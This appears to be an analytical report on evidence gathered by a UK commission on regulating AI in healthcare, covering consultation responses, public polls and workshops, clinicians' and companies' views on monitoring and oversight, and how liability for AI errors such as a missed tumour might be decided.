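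Respondents asked for continuous checks on how well a product works in real hospitals, particularly for "drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or the software change. BCS wanted companies to prove they could do this monitoring before they were allowed to sell anything. It also wanted an end to confidentiality agreements that stop hospitals from telling each other when a product fails.

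Some healthcare professionals did not know that the Yellow Card scheme covers devices. RCGP (2026), the submission from the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represents family doctors, reported that the scheme had received very few reports about AI despite anecdotes of problems. The College thought doctors were unsure what to report, especially when the harm was slight or built up slowly. For example, if an AI scribe drops one symptom in every fifty consultations, no single omission may seem worth reporting. The College wanted automatic monitoring alongside doctors' reports, which would help with this kind of fault.

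Several respondents proposed a new national system for reporting AI incidents, which could help someone spot the same fault at different hospitals. But a second scheme might add to the confusion if doctors don't know about the existing one. The College's proposal for a central system connected to the ones doctors already use seems more promising.

The demand for monitoring also conflicts with the demand for privacy. To find out whether its X-ray tool missed a tumour, a manufacturer needs to know which patients later had cancer. But some respondents insisted that monitoring should not give companies inappropriate access to patient records. In its submission, the trade association ABHI (2026) suggested that the NHS could let companies run their checks inside secure computer systems, where they would see the results but not the raw records. This would probably address the worry about leaks,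 but not the objection of patients who don't want companies to profit from their data at all.

Other concerns fit less easily into device law. The Faculty of Public Health pointed out that the rules address harm to individual patients, while some AI affects whole populations. For example, if a health board uses AI to decide where to send a mobile cancer screening unit, one district may go without screening year after year, even though the software misdiagnoses nobody. The Faculty wanted regulators to look for this kind of harm and to consider whether the MHRA should have explicit powers to pause such tools. The Professional Standards Authority, in its *Response to the call for evidence by the National Commission* (2026), also urged the Commission to do more about health inequalities.

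### A complete overhaul or better guidance?

The College of GPs and ABHI took nearly opposite views of the existing rules. The College ticked "complete overhaul" and "too loose", and called liability law unfit for AI. ABHI wrote that existing device law "remains sufficient for AI at this point" and that the law on defective products was broadly fit for purpose.

The College's main complaint was that regulation is fragmented. The MHRA, the Care Quality Commission and others each oversee part of the system, and GPs turn to regional NHS bodies whose advice varies. In a survey the College ran with the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, GPs named the lack of regulatory oversight as their second largest concern about AI. The College thought the NHS's clinical safety standards made matters worse because they expect every small practice to carry out much the same risk assessment.

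ABHI thought the law was sound but that the MHRA had not explained or enforced it well enough. It gave the example of a company that cautiously registered its AI scribe as a medical device and paid for the evidence, and could then have to bid against a rival that made similar claims but had done neither. ABHI wanted a manual of worked examples showing which products are devices, and clear rules on which software updates a company could make without seeking approval again. It preferred guidance to new legislation because a law written specifically for AI might soon be out of date.

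The College and ABHI agreed much more on specific proposals than on whether to replace the rules. The College, which had voted to replace them entirely, asked for consistent national guidance, rules proportionate to risk, clearer handling of patient data and a definition of when an update needs a fresh review. It also agreed that the MHRA's requirements for clinical evidence were sufficient. ABHI, which wanted to keep the law, asked for several of the same changes and for stronger enforcement.

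The College and ABHI disagreed about risk classes. The College thought AI tools in general practice should be at least class II by default, so that an outside body would assess them. ABHI wanted the controls to depend on what the AI part of each product does. In July 2026, the MHRA went against the College's position by deciding that scribes that only summarise are not medical devices.

ABHI's main opponent on liability was the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which answered only question 6. ABHI argued that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 already gives patients strong protection, and that the courts treat software within a medical device as part of a product. The lawyers accepted that the Act could in principle deal with new technology, but objected that an injured patient has to use it against a manufacturer with far more money, and perhaps against a software developer in another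 country.

These positions are compatible, since a law can be sound as written but too expensive for most people to use. The lawyers also raised a point that ABHI's argument does not cover. In a draft statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the view that the Act applies to products with AI built into them, but not to AI supplied only as software. On that view, a patient might have a claim under the Act if a faulty AI came inside a scanner, but not if the hospital had downloaded it. Both organisations pointed to the Law Commission's review of the Act, which was still under way, and ABHI wanted no change to the law until the review finished.

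### When the clinician and the AI disagree

Question 8 asked people about a clinician who overrides a correct AI tool and about one who follows an incorrect tool. The MHRA's summary does not separate the answers to the two scenarios. Some respondents would hold the clinician liable, some the hospital and some the manufacturer, and many wanted to divide liability according to the circumstances.

BCS worked through the second scenario in detail, on the principle that whoever has the most control over a risk, and knows the most about it, should have the main duty to prevent it. The manufacturer would be liable for errors it could have foreseen, such as those caused by poor data or a misleading display. The hospital would share the liability if it had not tested the tool on its own patients or trained its staff. The clinician would be liable for using the tool outside its approved purpose or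 ignoring a clear warning.

Suppose the X-ray tool calculates a 40% chance of cancer but displays only "no cancer found", and the doctor sends home a patient who has a tumour. Under BCS's approach, the manufacturer would bear much of the liability because the display left out the uncertainty. If the screen had shown the 40% and the doctor had not read it, the doctor would bear more of the liability.

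In the MHRA's first scenario, a clinician was wrong to override the AI. BCS did not really answer this, because it discussed the easier case of a clinician who had good reason to override. The Faculty of Public Health came closer. It would spread liability beyond the clinician if the software had made the right recommendation easy to miss, or if the hospital had pressed its staff to discount the AI's recommendations. Its general test was who had been best placed to prevent the harm.

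The College of GPs rejected both scenarios. It argued that calling the AI "correct" or "incorrect" misdescribes medicine, because the right decision also depends on the patient's wishes and circumstances. For example, an AI tool might recommend a blood thinner for a 90-year-old woman who decides, after talking to her doctor, not to take it. If she later has a stroke, the AI was right about the risk, but the doctor did nothing wrong. The College therefore did not want doctors to be automatically liable for overriding a tool if they can justify the decision.

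This is a good objection about treatment. It is weaker for the X-ray tool, because the scan either showed a tumour or did not, and the MHRA's question about a doctor who dismisses a correct finding still needs an answer.

All three organisations would judge each case by what the people involved could reasonably have known and done. That is fair to clinicians, but it leaves an injured patient unsure whom to sue. BCS accepted that case-by-case decisions were inevitable and asked the MHRA to publish typical cases with a default answer for each. This guidance might discourage some disputes, but courts would not have to follow it.

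### "Significant reform, but not a complete redesign"

The best-known claim about the results is that "all stakeholder groups support significant reform, but not a complete redesign", which the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare listed as a key finding in its research and engagement report. On the next page, the report described the public's views as "more mixed". The law firm Browne Jacobson also presented support for reform without a redesign as the headline finding, and Digital Health put it in the title of *People want reform of AI regulation in healthcare but not overhaul*.

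The claim is true of professionals, providers and industry but wrong about patients and the public, whose most popular answer was a complete overhaul. That answer led by only one percentage point, or two or three people in a group of about 250, so patients and the public were divided, and it would be just as wrong to say they preferred an overhaul. The Commission could have defended the narrower claim that no group had a majority for replacing the rules.

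The difference matters because the public was the group most worried about safety, and about a third of them had asked for the existing rules to be scrapped. It is harder to say what they wanted instead. The College of GPs chose the same option and then asked mostly for better guidance, so some of the public may have wanted something equally modest.

Respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages are not estimates of national opinion. The government, the MHRA and the commissioners publicised the questionnaire, and the MHRA offered posters for hospitals and surgeries, but someone who is indifferent to AI has little reason to respond. A patient who distrusts AI has more reason, as does a company that has just waited a year for a certificate. The gap between the public and industry could therefore be smaller in reality than in the responses. More self-selected responses would not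 have fixed this, and the Commission relied on separate polls for nationally representative figures.

The MHRA was not always careful about this distinction. It announced the findings, together with those of the polls and workshops, under the headline *MHRA landmark report reveals public views on AI in healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), and called the exercise "an extensive public consultation". Its claim of a "broad consensus" that the rules needed to adapt was better supported, at least for respondents, since more than 80% of each group wanted some change.

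The June summary of the responses is more cautious. The MHRA described it as a neutral account of respondents' views, not a conclusion about how well the current system works or a statement of future policy. In the foreword, Denniston and Hughes added that people's views became "more nuanced" when they could explore real examples and practical trade-offs. This is a fair caution about the questionnaire, which asked people to rate a whole body of law by ticking a box.

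The responses are more useful as a collection of arguments, because the strength of an argument about confidentiality agreements or blood thinners doesn't depend on how many respondents made it. But the summary omits much of the detail. techUK matched six of the MHRA's ten key findings to its own submission and said that its priorities were "strongly featured". Its submission may have had some influence, but findings such as "a clear call for a proportionate, lifecycle-based approach" are broad enough for almost any respondent to recognise their own views in them. The Health Innovation Network, whose members help the NHS to adopt new technology, also recognised its main points in the findings. But it noted in *Aligning vision and reality* that it had gone further by suggesting how the rules could work, with NICE's existing evidence standards used to decide how much proof each type of product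 should need.

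## What did patients and the public tell the Commission?

The Commission relied mainly on its research partner, the Health Foundation, to learn the views of people who had not answered the Call for Evidence. The Health Foundation contributed two polls, a review of earlier research and a series of public workshops. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, ran smaller workshops for people whom researchers often miss. The MHRA held an open question session online.

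| Activity | Date | People | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual survey | July to October 2025 | 8,000 members of the public, 2,027 NHS staff | Mostly by signing up to a panel for online surveys |
| National poll | December 2025 | 2,214 adults | Through a panel that recruits at random addresses |
| Workshops for three groups | March 2026 | 26 | Through charities |
| Public workshops | March and April 2026 | 78 | As a broad reflection of the UK population |
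| Open question session | 20 May 2026 | 363 live | By registering online |

When the final report came out, the MHRA said the Commission had gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year, and called this the largest exercise of its kind on healthcare technology in the UK. It did not explain the total, but the figure is hard to reach without counting the 10,027 people in the annual survey. According to the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), that survey ran from 30 July to 1 October 2025, so it was nearly over when the government announced the Commission on 26 September. The answers are still useful, but most of the 12,000 were answering a regular survey about technology in the NHS, and few of them can have known that a commission would read the results.

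### What 78 people wanted from the rules

The public workshops come closest to answering the Commission's questions, because participants learned about regulation before giving an opinion on it. The polling company Ipsos ran three workshops for the Health Foundation, partly online and partly in person, with people from York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Participants heard from experts and looked at real uses of AI and different ways to regulate it. They then discussed what the rules should be for, how to balance accuracy, speed and fairness, and what would make them trust a regulator's approach.

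In June the MHRA said 75 people took part. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* gives 78, and the MHRA also used 78 in September. The figure of 78 is better because Ipsos ran the workshops, although neither organisation has explained the difference.

For the Health Foundation, Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care*, combined the workshops with polling and set out principles for regulating AI. There are five, according to the MHRA, whose press release names four:

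- accuracy is the public's top priority;
- human oversight is a critical condition for using AI;
- regulation should be proportionate to the risk;
- AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

Ipsos also lists continuous monitoring as one of the main findings, though it is not among these four. Participants wanted someone to keep checking AI systems after hospitals started using them, with clear accountability and a regulator able to step in.

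Participants generally wanted a tool to match or beat the accuracy of the clinician who would otherwise do the job, "given enough time in a real-world setting". The phrase most naturally refers to a clinician who isn't rushed. If so, the standard is high, because a radiologist at the end of a long list of scans may well miss things she would otherwise have seen. An X-ray tool could do better than the hospital's actual performance and still fall short of that standard. Ministers had complained in their ten-year plan that the NHS demands perfection from new products when existing care is poor, so the public and the government may want different things here.

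Participants accepted lighter requirements for low-risk uses such as administration, provided "robust oversight" remained for every use. They also valued speed as a way to cut waiting times, though Ipsos describes it as a secondary benefit that comes "only after accuracy and oversight are assured".

This last finding is relevant to an idea the commissioners had favoured since January, which was to move some of the burden of proof to after a product goes on sale. Participants did not want regulators to rely solely on approval before sale. That supports stronger monitoring afterwards, but it gives much weaker support for asking companies to prove less beforehand, at least for a tool that diagnoses cancer.

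Representatives of the Commission helped to design the workshops and could watch the in-person discussions. Seeing people reason about a hard case probably taught them more than a table of percentages would have. But the people who design a workshop influence which options participants consider. The 78 participants were also too few to show what share of the country holds a view, however carefully Ipsos chose them. By the end, participants knew far more about regulation than most patients do, so a policy they accepted could still surprise people who had not taken part.

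### Young people, carers and people with a learning disability

The MHRA commissioned separate workshops to reach groups that might be underrepresented in ordinary deliberation, according to National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare*. National Voices worked with the charities Carers UK, the Association for Young People's Health and Learning Disability England to hold three two-hour online workshops, and paid participants for their time. The 26 participants were 11 people aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They discussed an AI scribe, a system that sorts patients by urgency and books their appointments, and a tool that helps with diagnosis.

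Like the participants in the larger workshops, most supported AI in healthcare if it came with safeguards and left professionals in charge, but their reasons were often more specific.

People with a learning disability set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions and wanted clear proof that a tool was safe before trusting it. They also wanted explanations in plain language and a simple way to give or refuse consent. They worried about services where the first contact is through a screen. A patient who can't use the booking system may lose an appointment even if the software makes no medical mistake, and participants in all three groups treated such exclusion as a safety risk.

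Carers doubted that AI could pick up emotional context. For example, a daughter may know that her father always tells doctors he is fine, but a system that sorts patients by their answers would treat that answer as accurate. The carers wanted professionals to oversee the tools, with clear benchmarks and a way to stop a system that was causing harm. They feared a two-tier service in which people with complicated needs or poor internet access waited longer. They disagreed about how much speed they would give up for more reassurance.

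The young people worried that a health service under pressure would use AI to take shortcuts. They expected rules to be in place before hospitals adopted AI widely, and objected to companies being involved without patients knowing. They were willing to let the NHS learn from errors, provided this did not give more people access to identifiable records. Emma Rigby, who runs the Association for Young People's Health, told National Voices that people often assume the young are enthusiastic about anything digital, but that "the reality is much more nuanced", and the polls support her.

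Six people cannot speak for everyone with a learning disability, and people in touch with a charity may have more help than most. Meeting online helped carers who cannot leave the house take part, but it kept out people without internet access, who would have had the most to say about digital exclusion. These limits matter less for spotting problems than for measuring opinion, because one carer can identify a real problem, such as her father's answers misleading the software, even if no other carer mentions it.

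### How the polls chose people

The Health Foundation's annual survey used an online panel run by the company Censuswide. People sign up for this panel themselves, and Censuswide selects enough of them to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and type of occupation. The December poll used Ipsos' KnowledgePanel. Ipsos recruits its members by inviting people who live at randomly drawn addresses, so nobody can volunteer. The panel has more than 25,000 members, of whom 2,214 answered the questions on AI.

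The method of recruitment is especially important for a survey about technology. A 75-year-old who joins an online panel is probably more comfortable with computers than other people her age. Including the right number of 75-year-olds, or giving their answers more weight, would not correct for that. The Health Foundation dealt with part of the problem by telephoning 240 people at risk of digital exclusion, who made up 3% of the public sample. Each met at least two of three conditions: being 65 or over, having a household income under £25,000, and having no qualifications from after the age of 18.

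Sampling random addresses has problems too, since many people ignore the invitation. Still, a random sample of 2,214 has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, or slightly more after weighting. A random sample of 8,000 would be about twice as precise, but the larger survey used an online panel, and its size does not correct for the kind of person who joins one. Where the two surveys disagree, the smaller one is probably more reliable.

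The MHRA and the Commission's leaders helped develop questions for the December poll, so a survey from outside the Commission's programme is a useful check. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 2,093 adults, which the company Focaldata carried out between 24 and 30 March 2026. Like the December poll, it used an online panel, so comparing the two can show whether different questions produce different answers but not whether online panels attract unusual people. The university also describes the weighting inconsistently. One page lists age, gender, region and vote at the 2024 election, while another lists education instead of vote.

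### More comfort with paperwork than with diagnosis

In the Health Foundation's survey, 66% of the public supported using AI for administration, such as sending letters or planning staff rotas, and 24% did not. Support was lower for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, with 54% in favour and 33% against. Support for administrative uses had risen by five points since 2024, while support for patient care uses had not changed.

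The December poll found the same pattern. Administrative tasks were the most acceptable, and people were least comfortable with AI that decided how urgently patients needed care or who should be seen first. Patients seem to have recognised that their place in the queue can affect their health as much as a diagnosis, even though hospitals might see these systems as tools for managing waiting lists and companies might sell them that way.

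Surveys differ on whether most people support AI in patient care, so it is safer to say that the public is divided than that a majority supports it. King's College London asked about the NHS using AI to help professionals with clinical decisions, and found 37% in favour and 38% against. Support was lower than in the Health Foundation's survey partly because more people took neither side (23%, compared with 13%). But even among people who did take a side, 49% were in favour in the King's survey, compared with about 62% in the Health Foundation's. The wording may have contributed to this difference, as may the earlier questions about chatbots in the King's survey, which could have made people think of a less reliable kind of AI.

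NHS staff were much keener on AI than the public. In the Health Foundation's survey, 80% of staff supported its use for patient care and 86% for administration. Half agreed that AI systems are more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, compared with 24% of the public. Staff may know more about what the tools can do, but they also stand to gain from less paperwork and do not bear the same risk as patients. The sample went beyond doctors and nurses, with more than 250 people in each of six occupational groups, including administrative and clerical staff.

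Opinion also differed between groups of the public. Among people who work in casual or the lowest-grade jobs or depend on state benefits, 22% expected AI to improve the quality of care and 28% expected it to make care worse. This was the only occupational group in which pessimists outnumbered optimists. Most of the rise in optimism since 2024 came from people in managerial and professional households. Women and people aged 16 to 24 were also less positive. King's College London found similar differences. In its findings, 46% of women and 30% of men opposed AI in clinical decisions, as did 49% of people aged 18 to 24 and 36% of those over 65.

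Earlier research had broadly similar findings. For a rapid review in December 2025, the Health Foundation screened 503 papers on British attitudes to AI in healthcare and kept 32, all original research published since 2020. Most found that a majority of participants accepted AI, particularly when it supported professionals rather than replacing them. But the studies varied widely in quality, many had small or unrepresentative samples, and few directly examined regulation. The oldest also predate ChatGPT, so their participants may have pictured something quite different from a chatbot or a scribe.

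Another weakness is that most of the 32 studies asked about hypothetical situations. Limited evidence from King's College London suggests this could affect the results. Of the 171 people who said a health professional had used an AI chatbot in a consultation with them, 54% were comfortable with it, while only 24% of the other respondents thought they would be. Experience may reassure people, but doctors may also be more willing to use a chatbot openly with patients who seem unlikely to mind.

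Many people had little idea how much AI the NHS uses. In the December poll, more than a quarter did not know where the NHS used it. In the King's College London survey, the typical guess was that 39% of GPs used AI to make clinical decisions, while the true figure, from a 2025 survey of GPs, was 8%.

### Who checks the AI?

Every study found strong support for human oversight. The Health Foundation asked people whether they would be happy for the NHS to use AI in six situations, telling half of them that staff would check the decisions and the other half that nobody was meant to. When AI chose a medicine or a course of treatment and staff checked it, 50% were happy and 35% were not. Support was markedly lower without the checks, with the largest gaps for diagnosis and treatment. Because the sample was split, the difference is good evidence that the human check itself changed people's answers.

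The December poll showed a similar fall for every use of AI it covered. In the review of earlier research, oversight was the condition people mentioned most consistently.

In the outside survey, King's College London asked when, if ever, people would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care that no professional reviewed. Only 36% said a professional would always have to review them. Some would accept unreviewed decisions for minor conditions (27%), or once the AI was proven to be as accurate as professionals (23%). Among people over 65, 47% insisted on professional review every time, compared with 21% of those aged 18 to 24. The youngest adults were the least likely to require review every time, even though they were the most opposed to clinical AI in general. The survey does not explain this, and the youngest group had only 222 people.

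People also disagreed about what oversight is for, and few seemed to think its only purpose was accuracy. King's College London asked people what should happen if an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis. Only 7% would follow the AI on the grounds that evidence showed it was more accurate, while 55% wanted a second doctor to review the case. A second review would be reassuring but would use up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

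Trust in doctors also had limits. In one version of a question, 58% trusted a doctor more than an AI system to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke. The figure fell to 45% when the question described the doctor as at the end of a long and busy shift. This fits the workshop participants' idea of comparing AI with a clinician who has enough time. It also suggests that people find a human check less reassuring if they picture someone doing it at the end of a long shift.

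Patients may want a human to check AI's work partly because it gives them someone to hold to account. King's College London asked who would be most responsible if AI helped a professional read a scan and a problem was missed. The most common answer was the professional using the AI, at 34%, while only 6% chose the company that developed it. Lawyers and clinicians might find that unfair, since a doctor has little control over how a company builds its software.

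### Safety before speed

The Health Foundation gave people five pairs of aims and asked which aim in each pair was more important.

| Aim | Share choosing it | Alternative | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools being available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules and regulations | 71% | Encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checking the output | 70% | Test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
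| Always getting health advice from a person | 55% | Health advice as quickly as possible | 45% |
| Tools being as accurate as possible | 50% | Being able to explain the results | 50% |

People clearly preferred evidence, rules and checks, but the question exaggerates how much these conflict with speed and with developing AI in the UK. Strict rules might encourage some companies to develop AI here if hospitals are more willing to buy products that have passed a demanding test. The Health Foundation itself pointed out that the choices are less clear-cut in practice. The answers show people's priorities but not how long a delay they would accept. Someone who puts evidence ahead of speed may accept a delay of three months but not three years.

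Differently worded questions produced a similar result. In the King's College London survey, 76% wanted official approval and regulation of any AI tool for patient care, even if that slowed adoption, while 17% would let doctors choose tools freely. However, the alternative offered was no official approval, so people who wanted a quick, light check would have had to give the same answer as people who wanted years of trials. The 76% figure therefore doesn't measure how demanding people think approval should be. In the December poll, people likewise put patient safety, accountability and explainability above innovation, speed and economic benefit as aims for regulation.

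The studies differ most on how much explanations matter. Participants in the public workshops put accuracy first, but respondents to the annual survey were evenly divided between accuracy and being able to explain a result. In National Voices' workshops, people cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about how the software worked. "Explain" may have meant different things in each study. A patient who asks why a tool marked her scan as suspicious wants something more practical than a description of the model, and an explanation that satisfies her could still be inadequate for an engineer.

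People's use of AI also does not quite match what they say about it. According to King's College London, 15% of the public had asked an AI chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Among people who had used chatbots for health, 21% had decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response. King's Health Partners (2026), a partnership between the university and London hospitals, reported that a quarter of those who had used chatbots for health had turned to AI because they were waiting too long for the NHS.

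These people are not necessarily inconsistent, because they may hold the NHS to a higher standard than a free app. The December poll found that trust in AI advice rose significantly when it came through the NHS or a health professional. But general chatbots mostly fall outside the device rules, so stricter approval of NHS tools would not help someone who consults ChatGPT while waiting for an appointment. If approval delayed the NHS's own version, people might rely on the chatbot for longer. An official version would not suit everyone either, as only 49% of people in England told the Health Foundation they would be happy to get AI-generated advice for non-urgent care through the NHS App.

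### Being told, and saying no

People wanted to know when the NHS was using AI in their care. King's College London asked about four uses: writing up an appointment, reading test results, reviewing X-rays and deciding a patient's place in the queue. For each, between 58% and 63% said that patients should be told in advance and allowed to opt out. The NHS has no legal duty to offer an opt-out when AI helps clinicians give direct care. The university also cited Patients Association research in which only 10% of patients said they had been clearly told when AI was used in their care.

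Participants in National Voices' workshops asked for much the same, and also for a person to talk to. Telling patients about AI is easier than letting them opt out. A doctor can switch off an AI scribe when a patient objects, but a hospital that uses AI to sort every X-ray by urgency would need a second queue for patients who refused, and those patients might wait longer. Nobody seems to have asked the public whether they would still opt out if it meant a delay.

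Opinion was more divided on the use of patient data. In the King's College London survey, 40% were comfortable with the NHS using their records to train AI if the data did not identify them, and 36% were uncomfortable. If the data could identify them, 33% were comfortable and 47% were uncomfortable. The Health Foundation's survey found that willingness to share data was fairly high overall, but varied with how sensitive the data was and with people's concerns about its use.

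### An hour of questions

On Wednesday 20 May 2026, the MHRA held a one-hour "Ask Me Anything" webinar with Denniston, Hughes and Tallon. It started at 9.30am, when many people with jobs would find it hard to attend. Of the 928 people who registered, 363 joined live. They and others sent in 180 questions, 79 beforehand and 101 during the session. There wasn't time to answer them all, so the speakers dealt with several and the MHRA kept the rest to inform the Commission's work.

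Many people asked about safety, how regulators would monitor AI that changes, who would be liable for harm, whether patients could opt out and what companies would do with patients' data. The MHRA concluded that support for AI depended on safeguards and was stronger for administrative uses. Other studies found the same, but people's questions are weak evidence of what they support. Someone who asks how AI could reduce paperwork may favour it, doubt it or have a product to sell, since the audience included organisations as well as patients.

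The session was more useful for letting the public question the people in charge. But it came late, in the month when the commissioners were due to consider their draft recommendations.

### Who was missing?

Two of the public workshops were held in England and one in Wales, with none in Scotland or Northern Ireland, although Thornton and colleagues describe the exercise as "UK-wide". Ipsos chose participants to reflect the UK population broadly, but this did not ensure that every part of the UK was included. Scotland has its own health service and Northern Ireland follows different device law, so people there might have raised problems that the workshop participants did not.

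Based on the Health Foundation's percentages, its public poll included about 640 people in Scotland and 240 in Northern Ireland. They could say whether they supported AI in patient care, but the multiple-choice format gave them little chance to explain how their own health service or its rules affected their answers.

Children were also missing, because the annual survey and National Voices' workshops started at 16 and the other polls covered only adults. A tool that reads children's scans needs testing on children, and parents may accept a different level of risk for their children than for themselves. Surveys that recruit from home addresses also tend to miss people in care homes.

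None of the studies appears to have set out to recruit people who were seriously ill, or patients whom an AI tool had already helped or harmed, though some probably took part by chance. A healthy 40-year-old who says that evidence matters more than speed is imagining a wait that would do her very little harm. Someone waiting for a cancer diagnosis might value speed more, or might be even less willing to risk a wrong answer.

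## What did clinicians, companies and lawyers tell the Commission?

In February and March 2026, the Commission used three sets of discussions to explore how AI tools go wrong on wards and who pays afterwards. The questionnaire and polls had recorded opinions but gave people little room to explain these subjects. The UK government summarised the discussions in its June report on the evidence.

| Discussion | Date | Who took part | Format |
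|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare professionals, run by the MHRA | February and March | 117 people from 31 organisations | Two-hour online focus groups on six preset themes |
| Companies, run by techUK and the MHRA | 2 February | Eight organisations, mostly AI healthcare companies | One meeting in London on liability and monitoring after sale |
| Lawyers and others, run by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the MHRA | 18 March | 18 organisations | One meeting on liability, based on a scenario |

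Like the small public workshops, these discussions cannot show how common a view is. The summaries give no numbers and name no speakers, so a statement that "participants" at the techUK meeting wanted something could refer to three companies or eight.

### Clinicians and the pressure to agree

The MHRA chose six themes in advance for the professionals: safety and effectiveness, clinical judgement, relationships with patients, workload and liability, governance, and monitoring in use. It also recorded issues outside these themes if they came up repeatedly or mattered a great deal in one session, and these included some of the most useful points.

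Participants distrusted evidence that consisted only of accuracy scores or time saved in controlled settings. They wanted to know whether patients did better in ordinary care, including patients with complicated conditions. Even accurate software might not help patients if, for example, it spots suspicious scans a week sooner but the hospital has no free appointments for the next test.

This kind of evidence is hard to collect before anyone uses the product, but the summary does not record clinicians agreeing to accept less proof at the start. Some may have wanted real-world trials before any hospital could buy the product.

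The professionals expected to remain accountable for decisions, with AI supporting their judgement. They also described several reasons why that judgement might weaken, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when it is wrong. They thought this risk was greater under time pressure, and when a system seemed authoritative or had been endorsed. If they are right, official approval could itself make doctors less careful, because a tired doctor may assume that somebody else has already done the checking.

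Participants also worried that clinicians would lose skills. A trainee radiologist who always sees the software's answer first may never develop the ability to question it that others gained by reading thousands of scans unaided. Participants also pointed out that hospitals need staff who can manage without the system when it fails. These were predictions by people who know the work, and the discussions did not measure whether anyone had lost skills. The concern is relevant to almost everything the public told the Commission, because patients want a human check, which is only useful if clinicians can still do the job without the software.

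Staff also have to feel able to disagree, which participants called "psychological safety". They thought junior staff were the most likely to lack it. A newly qualified nurse might see that the software has put a very ill patient too far down the queue, but say nothing because the consultant who introduced the system is proud of it. Device law can require a warning on the screen, but it can't do much to make the nurse feel able to speak up.

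Participants also complained that hospitals often treated governance as something to complete once, before a product went live. They had trouble recording near misses and tracking a tool's performance over time, and lacked the staff to do so continuously. They were also unsure whether the rules covered general-purpose AI. One part of the health service may not know that another has introduced a tool, so a family doctor might act on a hospital letter without realising that software had drafted it.

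### Companies and products that keep changing

The techUK meeting took place on the day the Call for Evidence closed, and used some of the Call's questions alongside practical scenarios. According to the UK government, the companies made the common complaint that the rules assume a fixed product. They also said that some AI is non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. An assessor therefore learns less from one good result with such a product than from one test of a more consistent device, such as a thermometer.

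The companies wanted regulators to judge risk by how a tool is built, how independently it acts and where a hospital uses it, as well as by the harm it could do. This is a sensible description of risk, but it would be awkward as a rule because an approved body certifies a product and could hardly issue a different certificate for each hospital. The idea works better as a guide to how closely each hospital should monitor the tool.

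On monitoring, the companies had fairly concrete suggestions:

- Manufacturers could build logging into their products, so that the software records its own performance.
- The logs could include how people respond to the tool. If doctors accept almost every result within two seconds, for example, they are probably not checking.
- A live record of safety assumptions could replace some of the fixed documents that assessors now read. It might note that the tool was tested on two types of scanner, and prompt a review when the hospital buys a third.
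- Staff could report problems from inside the patient record system.

Company participants thought the Yellow Card scheme suited AI poorly and that reports from clinicians would never be enough. Clinicians had said much the same about near misses. Their agreement is more persuasive than either view alone, because companies might like a system that relies less on complaints, but clinicians have no such reason to favour one.

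Logging has a drawback that the summary does not mention. A record showing that a doctor agreed with the software in two seconds could help a hospital redesign a bad screen, but it could also help a patient's lawyer show that the doctor was careless. Staff who know this may try to look diligent, perhaps by leaving the result open for a minute before accepting it.

The companies feared that clinicians would become "liability sinks", taking the blame for errors that came largely from the software or the system around it. They preferred clearer guidance on where a manufacturer's liability ends and a clinician's responsibility begins to a change in the law. Their concern for clinicians may well be sincere, since doctors who fear blame will avoid the products. But a change in the law is also the most likely way for the companies to end up with more of the liability.

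### Lawyers and the question of who pays

The third discussion brought together law firms, universities, regulators, bodies representing the NHS, and medical defence unions, which support doctors facing claims. The UK government's description of the participants does not mention patients' groups or AI companies. The organisers set five questions about the current law, the division of responsibility, expectations of manufacturers, the different companies in a supply chain, and general-purpose or consumer AI. Participants all discussed the same "anchor scenario", which included software updates, declining performance and pressure within an organisation to use AI.

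Participants thought existing law suited stable products and harm with a clear human cause. With AI, several companies may have contributed to one output, and nobody may be able to reconstruct why the system produced it. They said that, in practice, liability often falls on healthcare professionals who had little say in the tool's design or purchase and may not know that its software has changed. Calling a product "decision support" can reinforce this, because the label implies that a person made the decision.

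NHS Resolution's September guidance confirms that its schemes for paying negligence claims cover NHS care involving AI, even if an employee uses AI outside the approved process. The schemes don't cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence. An NHS hospital doctor would therefore rarely pay compensation herself, although the phrase "liability sink" can suggest otherwise. The health service would pay, but she could still face a complaint, a professional investigation and months of worry. The roundtable had made a similar point about money, that clinicians "and, by extension, the NHS" might carry most of the financial risk.

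### A missed tumour, step by step

This invented case combines the same problems as the roundtable's scenario. A hospital has used an AI tool for two years to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. The manufacturer updates the software in June. The hospital then replaces some of its scanners, and the tool's accuracy gradually falls. In October the tool reports "no cancer found" on a patient's X-ray. A doctor looks at the image, agrees and sends the patient home. Eight months later another hospital finds a tumour, which by then has spread.

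The best guide to how a court might treat the case is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The taskforce published it on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), nearly four months after the roundtable. The statement does not bind the courts, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes in *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), and it does not cover the law of Scotland or Northern Ireland.

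To succeed in a negligence claim, the patient has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, that they fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused her harm. The duty is the easiest of these to show, because clinicians owe one to their patients whether or not they use AI.

The standard of care is harder to determine. Under the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what she did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. The law firm Clyde & Co expects these tests to remain central, according to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), its account of how the statement applies to medicine. A court would hear experts on what a reasonable doctor would have done with this tool and this X-ray. Not understanding the tool or failing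 to check its output properly would count against the doctor.

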